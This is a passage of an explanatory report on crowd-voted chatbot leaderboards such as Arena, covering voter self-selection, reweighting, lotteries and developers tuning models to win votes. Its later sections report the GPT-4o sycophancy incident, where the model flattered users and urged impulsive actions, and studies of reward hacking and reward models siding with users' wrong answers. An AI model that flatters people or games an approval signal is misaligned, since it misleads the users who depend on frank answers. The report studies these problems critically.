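Small language communities could also be mistaken for organised groups. In the simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, one way to favour a model was to ask questions only in a language it handled well, such as Croatian. A few hundred Croatian teachers who discovered an arena in the same week would produce much the same voting pattern. The researchers suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a sudden flood of questions on one topic or in one language can't dominate. This keeps the teachers' votes but reduces the influence of each one. It could also give more weight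 to a language that hardly anyone uses on the site, where a handful of votes would then decide the result.

Specialists can also be mistaken for trolls. If nine visitors in ten prefer an answer that recommends bleach for a wool jumper, a textile conservator who keeps voting against it looks like a troll. Taking the median would ignore the conservator's low score, and a filter based on agreement might remove the conservator. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, mainly to make careless people think and to help identify bad votes. This would also let the conservator point out that bleach damages wool, but somebody would have to read the explanation, and many visitors would leave without voting if they had to write one.

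## Who takes part and whose preferences are missing

Even if an arena removed every troll and bot, its honest visitors could still be a poor sample of the people who use AI, because volunteers select themselves. They have to hear about a project, find time for it, enjoy it and keep coming back, and some people are more likely than others to do each of these.

Small differences at each stage of participation can multiply into a large imbalance. Suppose a town has equal numbers of programmers and nurses, but programmers are twice as likely to hear about an arena, 1.5 times as likely to have a free evening, twice as likely to enjoy comparing chatbots and 1.5 times as likely to return. The regular voters would then include nine programmers for every nurse, even though nobody was excluded.

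The number of votes in a language can depend more on who hears about a site than on how many people speak the language. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted votes on 23 models in a public dataset from Arena. English came first with 26,172 votes and Polish second with 4,842, ahead of Russian (3,530) and Chinese (2,565), even though Chinese has more than 20 times as many speakers as Polish.

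### What is known about contributors

OpenAssistant is one of the few volunteer projects to have asked its contributors about themselves. Kilcher and colleagues posted a survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and received replies from 270 people, about 2% of all contributors. Respondents were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. Their education and knowledge of AI varied much more, and 111 of them had never contributed to a community project before.

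The survey also has a selection problem. It reached people who used Discord and were active around the time of the announcement, and the researchers expected the most active contributors to be the most likely to reply. More than 95% of respondents were glad they had taken part, although only 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive. Anyone who got bored after one task and left probably never saw the survey. But a small group wrote much of the data, so a survey of active contributors may describe the dataset's authors better than a survey of everyone who signed up.

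Kilcher and colleagues suggest reducing the bias by giving contributors a random Wikipedia page as a topic. That would widen the range of subjects, but the contributors would still be the same young men.

Arena has not published a breakdown of its voters by age, sex, education or occupation. When the site had about 90,000 voters, Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", and 77% of the conversations were in English. Arena now describes a community that includes AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* lists age and country of residence among the data the site may collect, but the released votes include neither, so Khalaf and colleagues' only clue to who was voting was the language of the prompt.

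More votes reduce chance error in Arena's leaderboard, but they make it more representative only if they come from people who were missing before. A visitor who votes 500 times makes it less representative. Arena's FAQ nevertheless tells visitors that the more they vote, the more "reliable and representative" the leaderboard becomes.

The prompts people submit give some indirect evidence of who votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by prompt topic. About 30% concerned software or AI, which the researchers take as a sign that developers are over-represented. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known question for testing chatbots that most people with a problem to solve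 don't ask.

### When a skewed crowd changes the result

An unrepresentative crowd can still give the right answer. If young and older people both prefer model A 60% of the time, the total will be 60% whatever the mix of ages. With two groups, the error is:

error = (young people's share of the votes − their share of the population) × (young people's support for A − older people's support for A)

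If either bracket is zero, so is the error. Now suppose that the groups do differ.

| | Young people | Older people | Total for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose model A over model B | 60% | 35% | |
| Share of the votes | 80% | 20% | 55% |
| Share of the population | 35% | 65% | About 44% |

The raw total is 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 35% = 55%, so model A wins. Post-stratification weights each group's answers by its share of the population instead of its share of the voters. With the same votes, the total becomes 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 35% = 43.75%, and model B wins. On Arena's scale, model A goes from 35 points ahead to 44 points behind.

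The correction makes the result less precise. Each young person's vote now counts as 0.35 / 0.80, or about 0.44 of a vote, and each older person's as 0.65 / 0.20, or 3.25 votes. If there were 1,000 votes, the 200 from older people would carry most of the weight, and the result would be about as precise as one from 440 equally weighted votes. The margin of error would grow from about 3 points to about 4.5, which is still small enough for model B's win to be real.

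### HUMAINE's paid sample

How much it matters that some people are left out depends on how much groups disagree about chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the largest test so far, HUMAINE, which compared 28 models using 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain.

Participants came from 22 overlapping groups, or strata, in the United States and Britain. Six were age bands (three per country), eight were ethnic groups (four per country), and eight were political affiliations (three American and five British). A person could take part once for each group they belonged to. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically spent about 15 minutes on the task.

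Each participant chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Both models received the same messages, so neither got easier follow-up questions. An automatic monitor warned people who made little effort, and the researchers removed those with three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample. Participants then picked an overall winner, as well as a winner or a tie on each of four criteria: task performance; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety.

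The conversations covered quite different subjects from Arena's. Health was the most common, at 12.9%, followed by sport at 8.8%, and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help. The two studies sorted topics differently, and people paid to talk to a chatbot may choose subjects they wouldn't otherwise raise. Even so, the contrast supports the view that Arena attracts unusually many developers.

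The researchers analysed the votes with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups:

advantage of A over B = (general skill of A − general skill of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B)

The group adjustment combines separate effects for a voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The advantage then gives the chance of each outcome, where T is larger for questions on which people often choose a tie:

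P(A wins) = e^(advantage) / (e^(advantage) + e^(−advantage) + T)

P(tie) = T / (e^(advantage) + e^(−advantage) + T)

B's chance is whatever remains. If T is 0.22 and A's general skill is 0.2 higher than B's, a voter with no group adjustment would choose A about 54% of the time and B about 36%, with the rest ties. If older people's adjustments favour B by 0.3, A's advantage among them is −0.1, and they would choose B about 50% of the time and A about 41%. When there is little evidence that a group differs from the rest, the calculation pulls its adjustments towards zero. The last step weights the groups by their share of the census population.

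Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

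Some of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate. But chance would have moved models in the political and ethnic groups too, and the strata were similar in size, so it probably doesn't explain why age mattered most. Older people also found it harder to choose, declaring an overall tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

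The kind of question made a much larger difference to ties. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may not have tested their safety. A conversation about football, for example, gives a chatbot little opportunity to do anything dangerous. An overall vote on an ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence about safety, even if the voters represent the public well.

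All three researchers work at Prolific, which sells access to research participants and supplied the people for this study. Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers need recruited samples, and its *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes both the leaderboard and the company's participant pool. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check the results.

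In a later update from Prolific, covering 51 models and 23,707 people up to June 2026, demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. Model rankings can still differ noticeably between groups. If one group chooses model A 55% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 45% of the time, group membership explains just 1% of the variation in votes by the usual statistical measure, yet the groups have different winners. Knowing a person's age hardly helps to predict a single vote, but across thousands of votes, a small difference can reorder models with close scores. Most real gaps are probably smaller than the 25-point gap between young and older people in the earlier example.

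Demographic gaps in preference may be wider on personal questions. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) studied which chatbot answers to dilemmas people preferred and found significant demographic divides. Wording features such as tentative phrasing helped predict which groups would like an answer.

### What reweighting cannot fix

Post-stratification requires information about the voters, so it can't be used with the French arena compar:IA or Arena's public data. Jung and colleagues suggest reweighting the questions instead. They built a tool that lets people choose the topics they care about and see how the ranking changes, and tried it with ten practitioners. A hospital could give more weight to medical questions, but the votes on those questions would still come from Arena's visitors, few of whom may be doctors or patients.

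Analysts can't give more weight to a group that is absent, because there are no votes to multiply. If nobody over 75 takes part, an analyst has to either leave that group out or assume its members agree with 60-year-olds. HUMAINE puts everyone aged 55 or over in one group, so many office workers in their late fifties could hide the views of a few people in their eighties. It did not stratify by gender, education or income, and its results don't cover people outside the United States and Britain.

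Volunteers may also differ from other people of the same age. A 70-year-old who compares chatbots for fun probably isn't typical of 70-year-olds. Suppose that in the earlier example, the older volunteers choose model A 35% of the time, but older people in general would choose it 55% of the time. The true figure for the population is 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 55%, or about 57%. The raw total of 55% was nearly right, and reweighting moved it to 44% and made the wrong model the winner. The same doubt remains about the Moral Machine, even though reweighting barely changed its American results.

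Correcting for age, ethnicity and politics separately can miss people whose views depend on a combination of them. Petrova and colleagues tested this using the share of ties in each combined group. In the United States, adding the separate effects of age and politics predicted this share well. In Britain, the prediction for one combination of ethnicity and politics was off by 8.5 percentage points, but some of these groups were tiny, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

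The best protection against self-selection is a recruited panel, such as the one Epoch AI (2026) used to poll 2,015 American adults about AI in October 2026. The polling company Ipsos recruits the panel by sampling addresses, so it can include people who would never look for a survey or an arena, although they can still decline. Prolific's participants are more like volunteers, because they signed up to do paid studies online.

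### When an average hides opposed groups

Even a perfectly representative sample produces a misleading average if groups want different things. In the earlier example, model B wins after reweighting, but a single ranking doesn't show that 60% of young people still prefer model A.

Khalaf and colleagues examined an alternative from voting theory called a maximal lottery. A lottery assigns each model a probability of being picked at random, and it is maximal if no model or mixture of models would beat it more than half the time.

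The idea is easiest to see when preferences form a cycle. Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of battles, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. Each model wins 80% of its battles against one rival and 20% against the other, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing, which is wrong for all three pairs. The maximal lottery picks each model a third of the time. Against A, it ties when it picks A, wins 20% of the time when it picks B, and wins 80% of the time when it picks C, for an average of 50%. The average is the same against B or C, whereas always picking A would lose to C 80% of the time.

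Maximal lotteries also handle copies well. If a developer enters two identical versions of a model, the two split the probability that the model would have had alone, and the other models' chances stay the same.

The weakness of these lotteries is that a small change in who votes can sharply change the result. Suppose Spanish speakers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while English speakers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 80% to 20%. The two groups disagree only about A and C. When English speakers cast 51% of the votes, A narrowly beats C overall, and the lottery always picks A. When they cast 49%, C narrowly beats A, and the lottery picks C almost half the time.

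Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, whose probabilities are set to give the best possible result for whichever group does worst. The table shows each lottery's win rate against the opponent that does best against it. No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, because the opponent could be an identical lottery.

| Lottery | Chance of picking A, B and C | Lowest win rate among English speakers | Lowest win rate among Spanish speakers |
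|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal, 51% of votes from English speakers | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Maximal, 49% of votes from English speakers | 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | 35% | 35% |
| Robust | 67%, 33%, 0% | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery is 10 points worse for English speakers than always picking A, and 20 points better for Spanish speakers. It doesn't depend on what share of the votes each group casts. An analyst can choose a milder version that allows for only a limited change in the mix of voters, such as 10% of the weight moving from one group to another.

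On the Arena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided its probability among four models from different companies. When Khalaf and colleagues tested both lotteries on votes they had set aside, the robust one did better for the worst-served language group and slightly worse for the best-served ones. Its win rate was about 2 points lower on these votes than on the original data, compared with a drop of 6 points for the ordinary lottery. HUMAINE votes grouped by ethnicity showed a similar trade-off. The researchers also looked at political groups but not at age, where HUMAINE's own analysis had found the most disagreement.

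The evidence that language groups want different models is weaker than it first appears. Khalaf and colleagues report "reversal rates" of 42% to 47% for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement. A reversal rate is the chance that two random votes come from language groups that favour opposite models. It can't exceed 50%, and it doesn't measure how strongly either group feels. In the most extreme pair, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 while Chinese, Polish and Russian speakers preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the Chinese result came from five battles. The 23 models form 253 possible pairs, so a few would show this pattern by chance.

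Robust lotteries also depend on which groups the analyst names. They don't help left-handed people or people over 75 unless someone has recorded who they are, and a very small group with erratic votes could have a large effect on the result. The lotteries are most useful to a company that can offer several models and wants a shortlist that serves everyone tolerably. If that company knows a visitor writes in Spanish, it would do better to offer the model Spanish speakers like most than to pick one at random. A developer training a single chatbot for everyone can't use a lottery this way and has to decide how much to reduce one group's satisfaction to increase another's.

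## What happens when developers optimise for the crowd's approval

Votes from a perfectly representative crowd can still mislead if developers work hard enough to win them. According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose voters like both sound advice and a friendly tone. At first, the developers with the most skill and money tend to do best at both, so the models that win the most votes also tend to give the soundest advice. Then one developer discovers that opening every answer with a compliment wins extra votes. Compliments are much easier to add than knowledge about wool, so rivals copy the idea. People vote as honestly as before, but their votes are now a worse guide to how sound the advice is.

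A developer can optimise for approval by testing several variants and releasing the one the crowd likes best, by training on the crowd's questions and votes, or by using approval directly as a reward. Selection can only choose among behaviours that the variants already have, while training can give a model new ones. Direct reward optimises for approval most strongly, because the training procedure keeps searching for anything that raises it.

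### How picking the best variant inflates a score

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants. Each measured score includes a random error with standard deviation s, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The developer keeps the variant with the highest score, which random error has probably inflated.

| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score | Inflation if s is 10 points |
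|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | About 6 |
| 10 | 1.5s | About 15 |
| 27 | 2.0s | About 20 |
| 50 | 2.2s | About 22 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the error as about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so reducing it to 10 points takes about 1,200 votes.

Votes cast after the release don't favour the lucky variant, because the developer chose it before those votes were cast. If the test votes stay in the calculation, an inflation of 15 points falls to about 7.5 after 1,200 new votes and to 1.5 after 10,800. The inflation disappears at once if the operator discards the test votes.

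Real variants also differ in how much people like them. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer tests 50 of them with 3,000 votes each. The winner will then score about 47 points above the average variant. Luck accounts for about 4 of those points, and the other 43 would remain after any number of new votes because voters really do prefer the winner. Whether it also gives better answers depends on why people voted for it.

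### What The Leaderboard Illusion found

Researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions combined records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models under codenames, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them.

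The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's image leaderboard. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

The researchers then tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

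Private variants also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives, but a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could often request only 20% of the data from its battles. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, or 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined.

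To test how useful such data was, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of time, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
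|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same. Some of the increase may be ordinary learning, because the other training data concentrated on instructions, languages, mathematics and code, and may have offered less practice with the questions people ask in an arena. Repeated questions might also help, since 7.3% of December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

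The study also criticised the way Arena retired models. The operators listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 were averaging ten battles or fewer over seven weeks in spring 2025. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, and the questions had changed. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model unusually good at Russian might have deserved a higher score than the one it retired with.

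### Arena's reply

The company disputed most of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Claim in the study | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fresh votes shrink it to zero |
| Identical copies got noticeably different scores | The margins of error overlapped, so this was ordinary noise |
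| An unstated policy favoured a few large companies | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed |
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models made up 40.9% of the arena, counting those with downloadable weights |
| Arena data improved performance by up to 112% | ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't apply to the arena |

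LMArena is right that luck adds little. For 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives about 14 points, close to the company's 11. The study's estimate of 50 points comes from variants that differ, and it depends on how large the researchers assumed those differences were. A summary box in the paper still gives a larger figure, 100 points for ten variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the company objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences, and argues that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

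The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. The study separately counts models with downloadable weights but more restrictive licences, at 29.7%. Adding that to the 8.9% gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena's objection to the training experiment is fair but incomplete. ArenaHard results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, which is why developers use ArenaHard to predict how their models will rank. But a correlation across many models may not hold for one trained on arena data, and nobody tested this by entering the three Cohere models in the arena.

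On preferential treatment, LMArena had said in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that it tested new models with both commercial and open-source developers. But after the study, it promised to say explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the rule hadn't been obvious.

The programmer Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought LMArena's early replies avoided the main problem. Developers could test dozens of variants, publish one and keep the other scores secret, which rewarded them for tailoring models to voters. LMArena had argued that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. That stops developers from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but readers still can't see how many variants a developer tested.

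Both sides had something to gain. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and the study began after the company noticed that one of them appeared in few battles. The researchers disclosed this. LMArena was defending its main product, and it later began selling private evaluations to the companies it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even the appearance of influence could damage trust in the rankings.

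### What Arena has changed

The study proposed five reforms. Arena's policy, as it stood in October 2026, adopts one of them clearly.

| Proposed reform | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, permanently | Developers get the results privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no published limit |
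| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also addressed inflated scores. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The "preliminary" label it has used since September 2025 applies regardless of how many variants a developer tested, but the policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove it. The label warns readers that a score may be partly luck, but they still can't see how many variants the developer tried, a number Willison wanted in a footnote beside the top model.

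The former OpenAI engineer Andrej Karpathy suggested ranking models instead by how much people use them through OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models. Those companies have real tasks and pay for what they use, so they have a reason to choose well. Willison notes that one very large customer could distort the results.

The behavioural measures in Arena's agent leaderboard can go wrong in the same way as votes. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got everything right earned nothing. A developer optimising for that score could have gained by having its model make mistakes that were easy to fix. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge, so getting something right the first time counts.

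### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it entered a version built for voters in the arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, that differed substantially from the one people could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the arena version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the downloadable model.

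LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In them, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, while the public version was more concise. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025), the public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was a fall of 30 places, but The Decoder cautions that the gaps between scores were often marginal. The public version did better on an index that combines many benchmarks, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranked it 15th of 101 models at its release.

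Luck across Meta's 27 private tests can't fully explain the difference between the two versions, because their answers were visibly different. The experimental version's score reflected voters' real preference for its answers, but people used that score to judge another model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

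Arena's policy now covers part of this case. A developer that wants a score for a model before its official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test that version.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' approval. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

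OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. After training a model on example answers, the company uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

Suppose someone has written a furious message to their sister at midnight and asks whether to send it. A frank answer would be to wait until morning, while a flattering one would be that their anger is justified and they should send it. The scores below are invented.

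| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reward based on thumbs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Total if thumbs count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours the frank answer when thumbs ratings carry a small weight and the flattering one when they carry a larger weight, although nobody has decided that flattery is desirable. People rate an answer soon after reading it, before they know how the sister will react, and few go back the next day to change a thumbs-up.

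OpenAI did not blame user feedback alone. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. The company's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that combined they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

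The checks before release didn't stop the update. The standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group given the new model with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

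The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training makes a model better at winning approval, flattery will probably look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. The testers' unease was more informative because they were comparing the model with a written standard of behaviour.

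OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be closer to what people endorse on reflection, but it is harder to measure, and someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

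### Research on learning from approval

Meta reached a more cautious conclusion about clicks while developing chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The team trained small models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. It judged the thumbs-up predictor unsuitable as a direct reward because of reward hacking (a model learning to raise a score without doing what it is meant to measure) and flattery at the end of conversations.

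The team used the two predictors only to help choose which sample answers to train on. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers. The team filtered these pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer longer answers or more emojis.

In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The best raised engagement "depth" by 19.4%. But engagement was the team's target, and a week of heavier use can't show whether people were later glad they had spent the time.

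Written feedback may be more useful than clicks, because it can show what went wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to learn from what people wrote in real chat logs, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of the feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

A reward model used in place of live clicks may also favour agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five open reward models by taking multiple-choice questions they had judged correctly and adding a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer between 22% and 55% of the time on MMLU, and between 25% and 87% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to agree with mistaken users.

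The researchers also tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity associated with agreement. This often helped, but it raised one model's rate of switching on the mathematics problems from 76% to 89%.

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. The experiment trained for warmth directly rather than rewarding approval, but rewarding approval may also make a model warmer.

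Two studies from late 2026 question how much human preferences are to blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traced sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose developers had published the whole training process. It appeared mainly while the models were learning from general text and then from example answers, before any training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes mixed earlier evidence. One study had found sycophancy in models trained only on general text, but the result didn't replicate on OpenAI's models. Another found that preference datasets reward a broader, social kind of sycophancy. In that study, chatbots shown a moral conflict took the user's side in 48% of cases, whichever side that was.

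These findings don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. A model can become sycophantic in early training and then grow more or less so, depending on what developers reward. Open models generally haven't learned from the clicks of hundreds of millions of users, so they are an imperfect guide to ChatGPT. But the findings suggest that removing the thumbs-up signal wouldn't be enough to make a model frank.

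Developers' decisions also affect who is responsible. *Don't Blame The Preferences* objects that the usual explanation blames users' taste for results that developers' decisions may have caused, even though developers tend to benefit from extra engagement and users bear most of the risk. In the GPT-4o case, users clicked on the answers they liked, but OpenAI chose to turn those clicks into a reward and set how much they counted.

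## Quick votes compared with considered judgement

Optimising for approval does less harm when approval is a good guide to what people would endorse on reflection. That depends partly on how much voters know when they vote. Anyone can easily check a cited claim by clicking on the link and seeing whether the page supports it.

### Citations that support nothing

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks from visitors who compared chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, an automated system split each answer into claims and downloaded the page cited for each one. A language model then judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. The researchers added these counts to the Bradley-Terry calculation, much as LMSYS had done with length and formatting:

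P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength gap + coefficient × difference)))

The difference is how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, on a scale that makes the features comparable. If the models are equally strong and the difference is one unit, A has a 50% chance of winning with a coefficient of 0 and a 57% chance with a coefficient of 0.29.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis of an arena for questions about scientific literature. The table's percentages come from applying the formula to two equally strong models.

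| Answer A has more of this | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

Search Arena's voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. The simplest explanation is that most people noticed the links but didn't open them. These results are correlations, though, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that people liked.

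SciArena's voters preferred answers with citations that supported the claim and penalized answers with citations that didn't. Length also had a smaller effect on their votes than in Search Arena, Vision Arena (0.27) or Chatbot Arena (0.25). The initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training for the task.

The voters' expertise may not explain the difference, because the two arenas also differed in other ways. SciArena gave both models the same papers to work from and removed bold text and bullet points from their answers. It also counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so its voters may have penalized contradicting citations and overlooked irrelevant ones.

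A reanalysis complicates the comparison. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and controlled for several features at once, including how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. For each standard deviation of difference between two answers, citing a wider range of sources raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while having more citations in total lowered it by 3.5 points. Length no longer had a significant effect, but unique content added 4.2 points. The researchers who voted on SciArena may therefore have liked longer answers because they contained more content.

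Expertise doesn't always have this effect. Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset in which 31 annotators with PhD-level training judged answers to research questions. Longer answers gained 21.4 points. The annotators penalised answers by 10.1 points when citations didn't match the reference list, which suggests that they were reading closely. But Hou and colleagues didn't test whether the cited papers supported the claims, so only one analysis supports SciArena's most encouraging result.

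### An audit by a competitor

Surge AI, a labelling company that competes with Arena, judges arena voters much more harshly. It checked 500 votes from LMArena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a voter preferred an answer stating that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, at 117 square inches compared with about 64.

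The example is convincing, but the 52% figure isn't, because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who graded them, whether the graders knew which answer had won or how it treated ties. If the graders simply picked the better of two answers, random votes would have disagreed with them about half the time, so 52% disagreement in a random sample would mean that votes contain no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with Search Arena, where experts chose the same answer as the voter in 68% of cases, excluding ties, although that check covered only 100 examples.

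Surge AI contrasts Arena's "two-second" votes with the judgements of its own experts, who may spend hours on an answer, but it provides no measurements of how long Arena's visitors take. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result and has since launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote.

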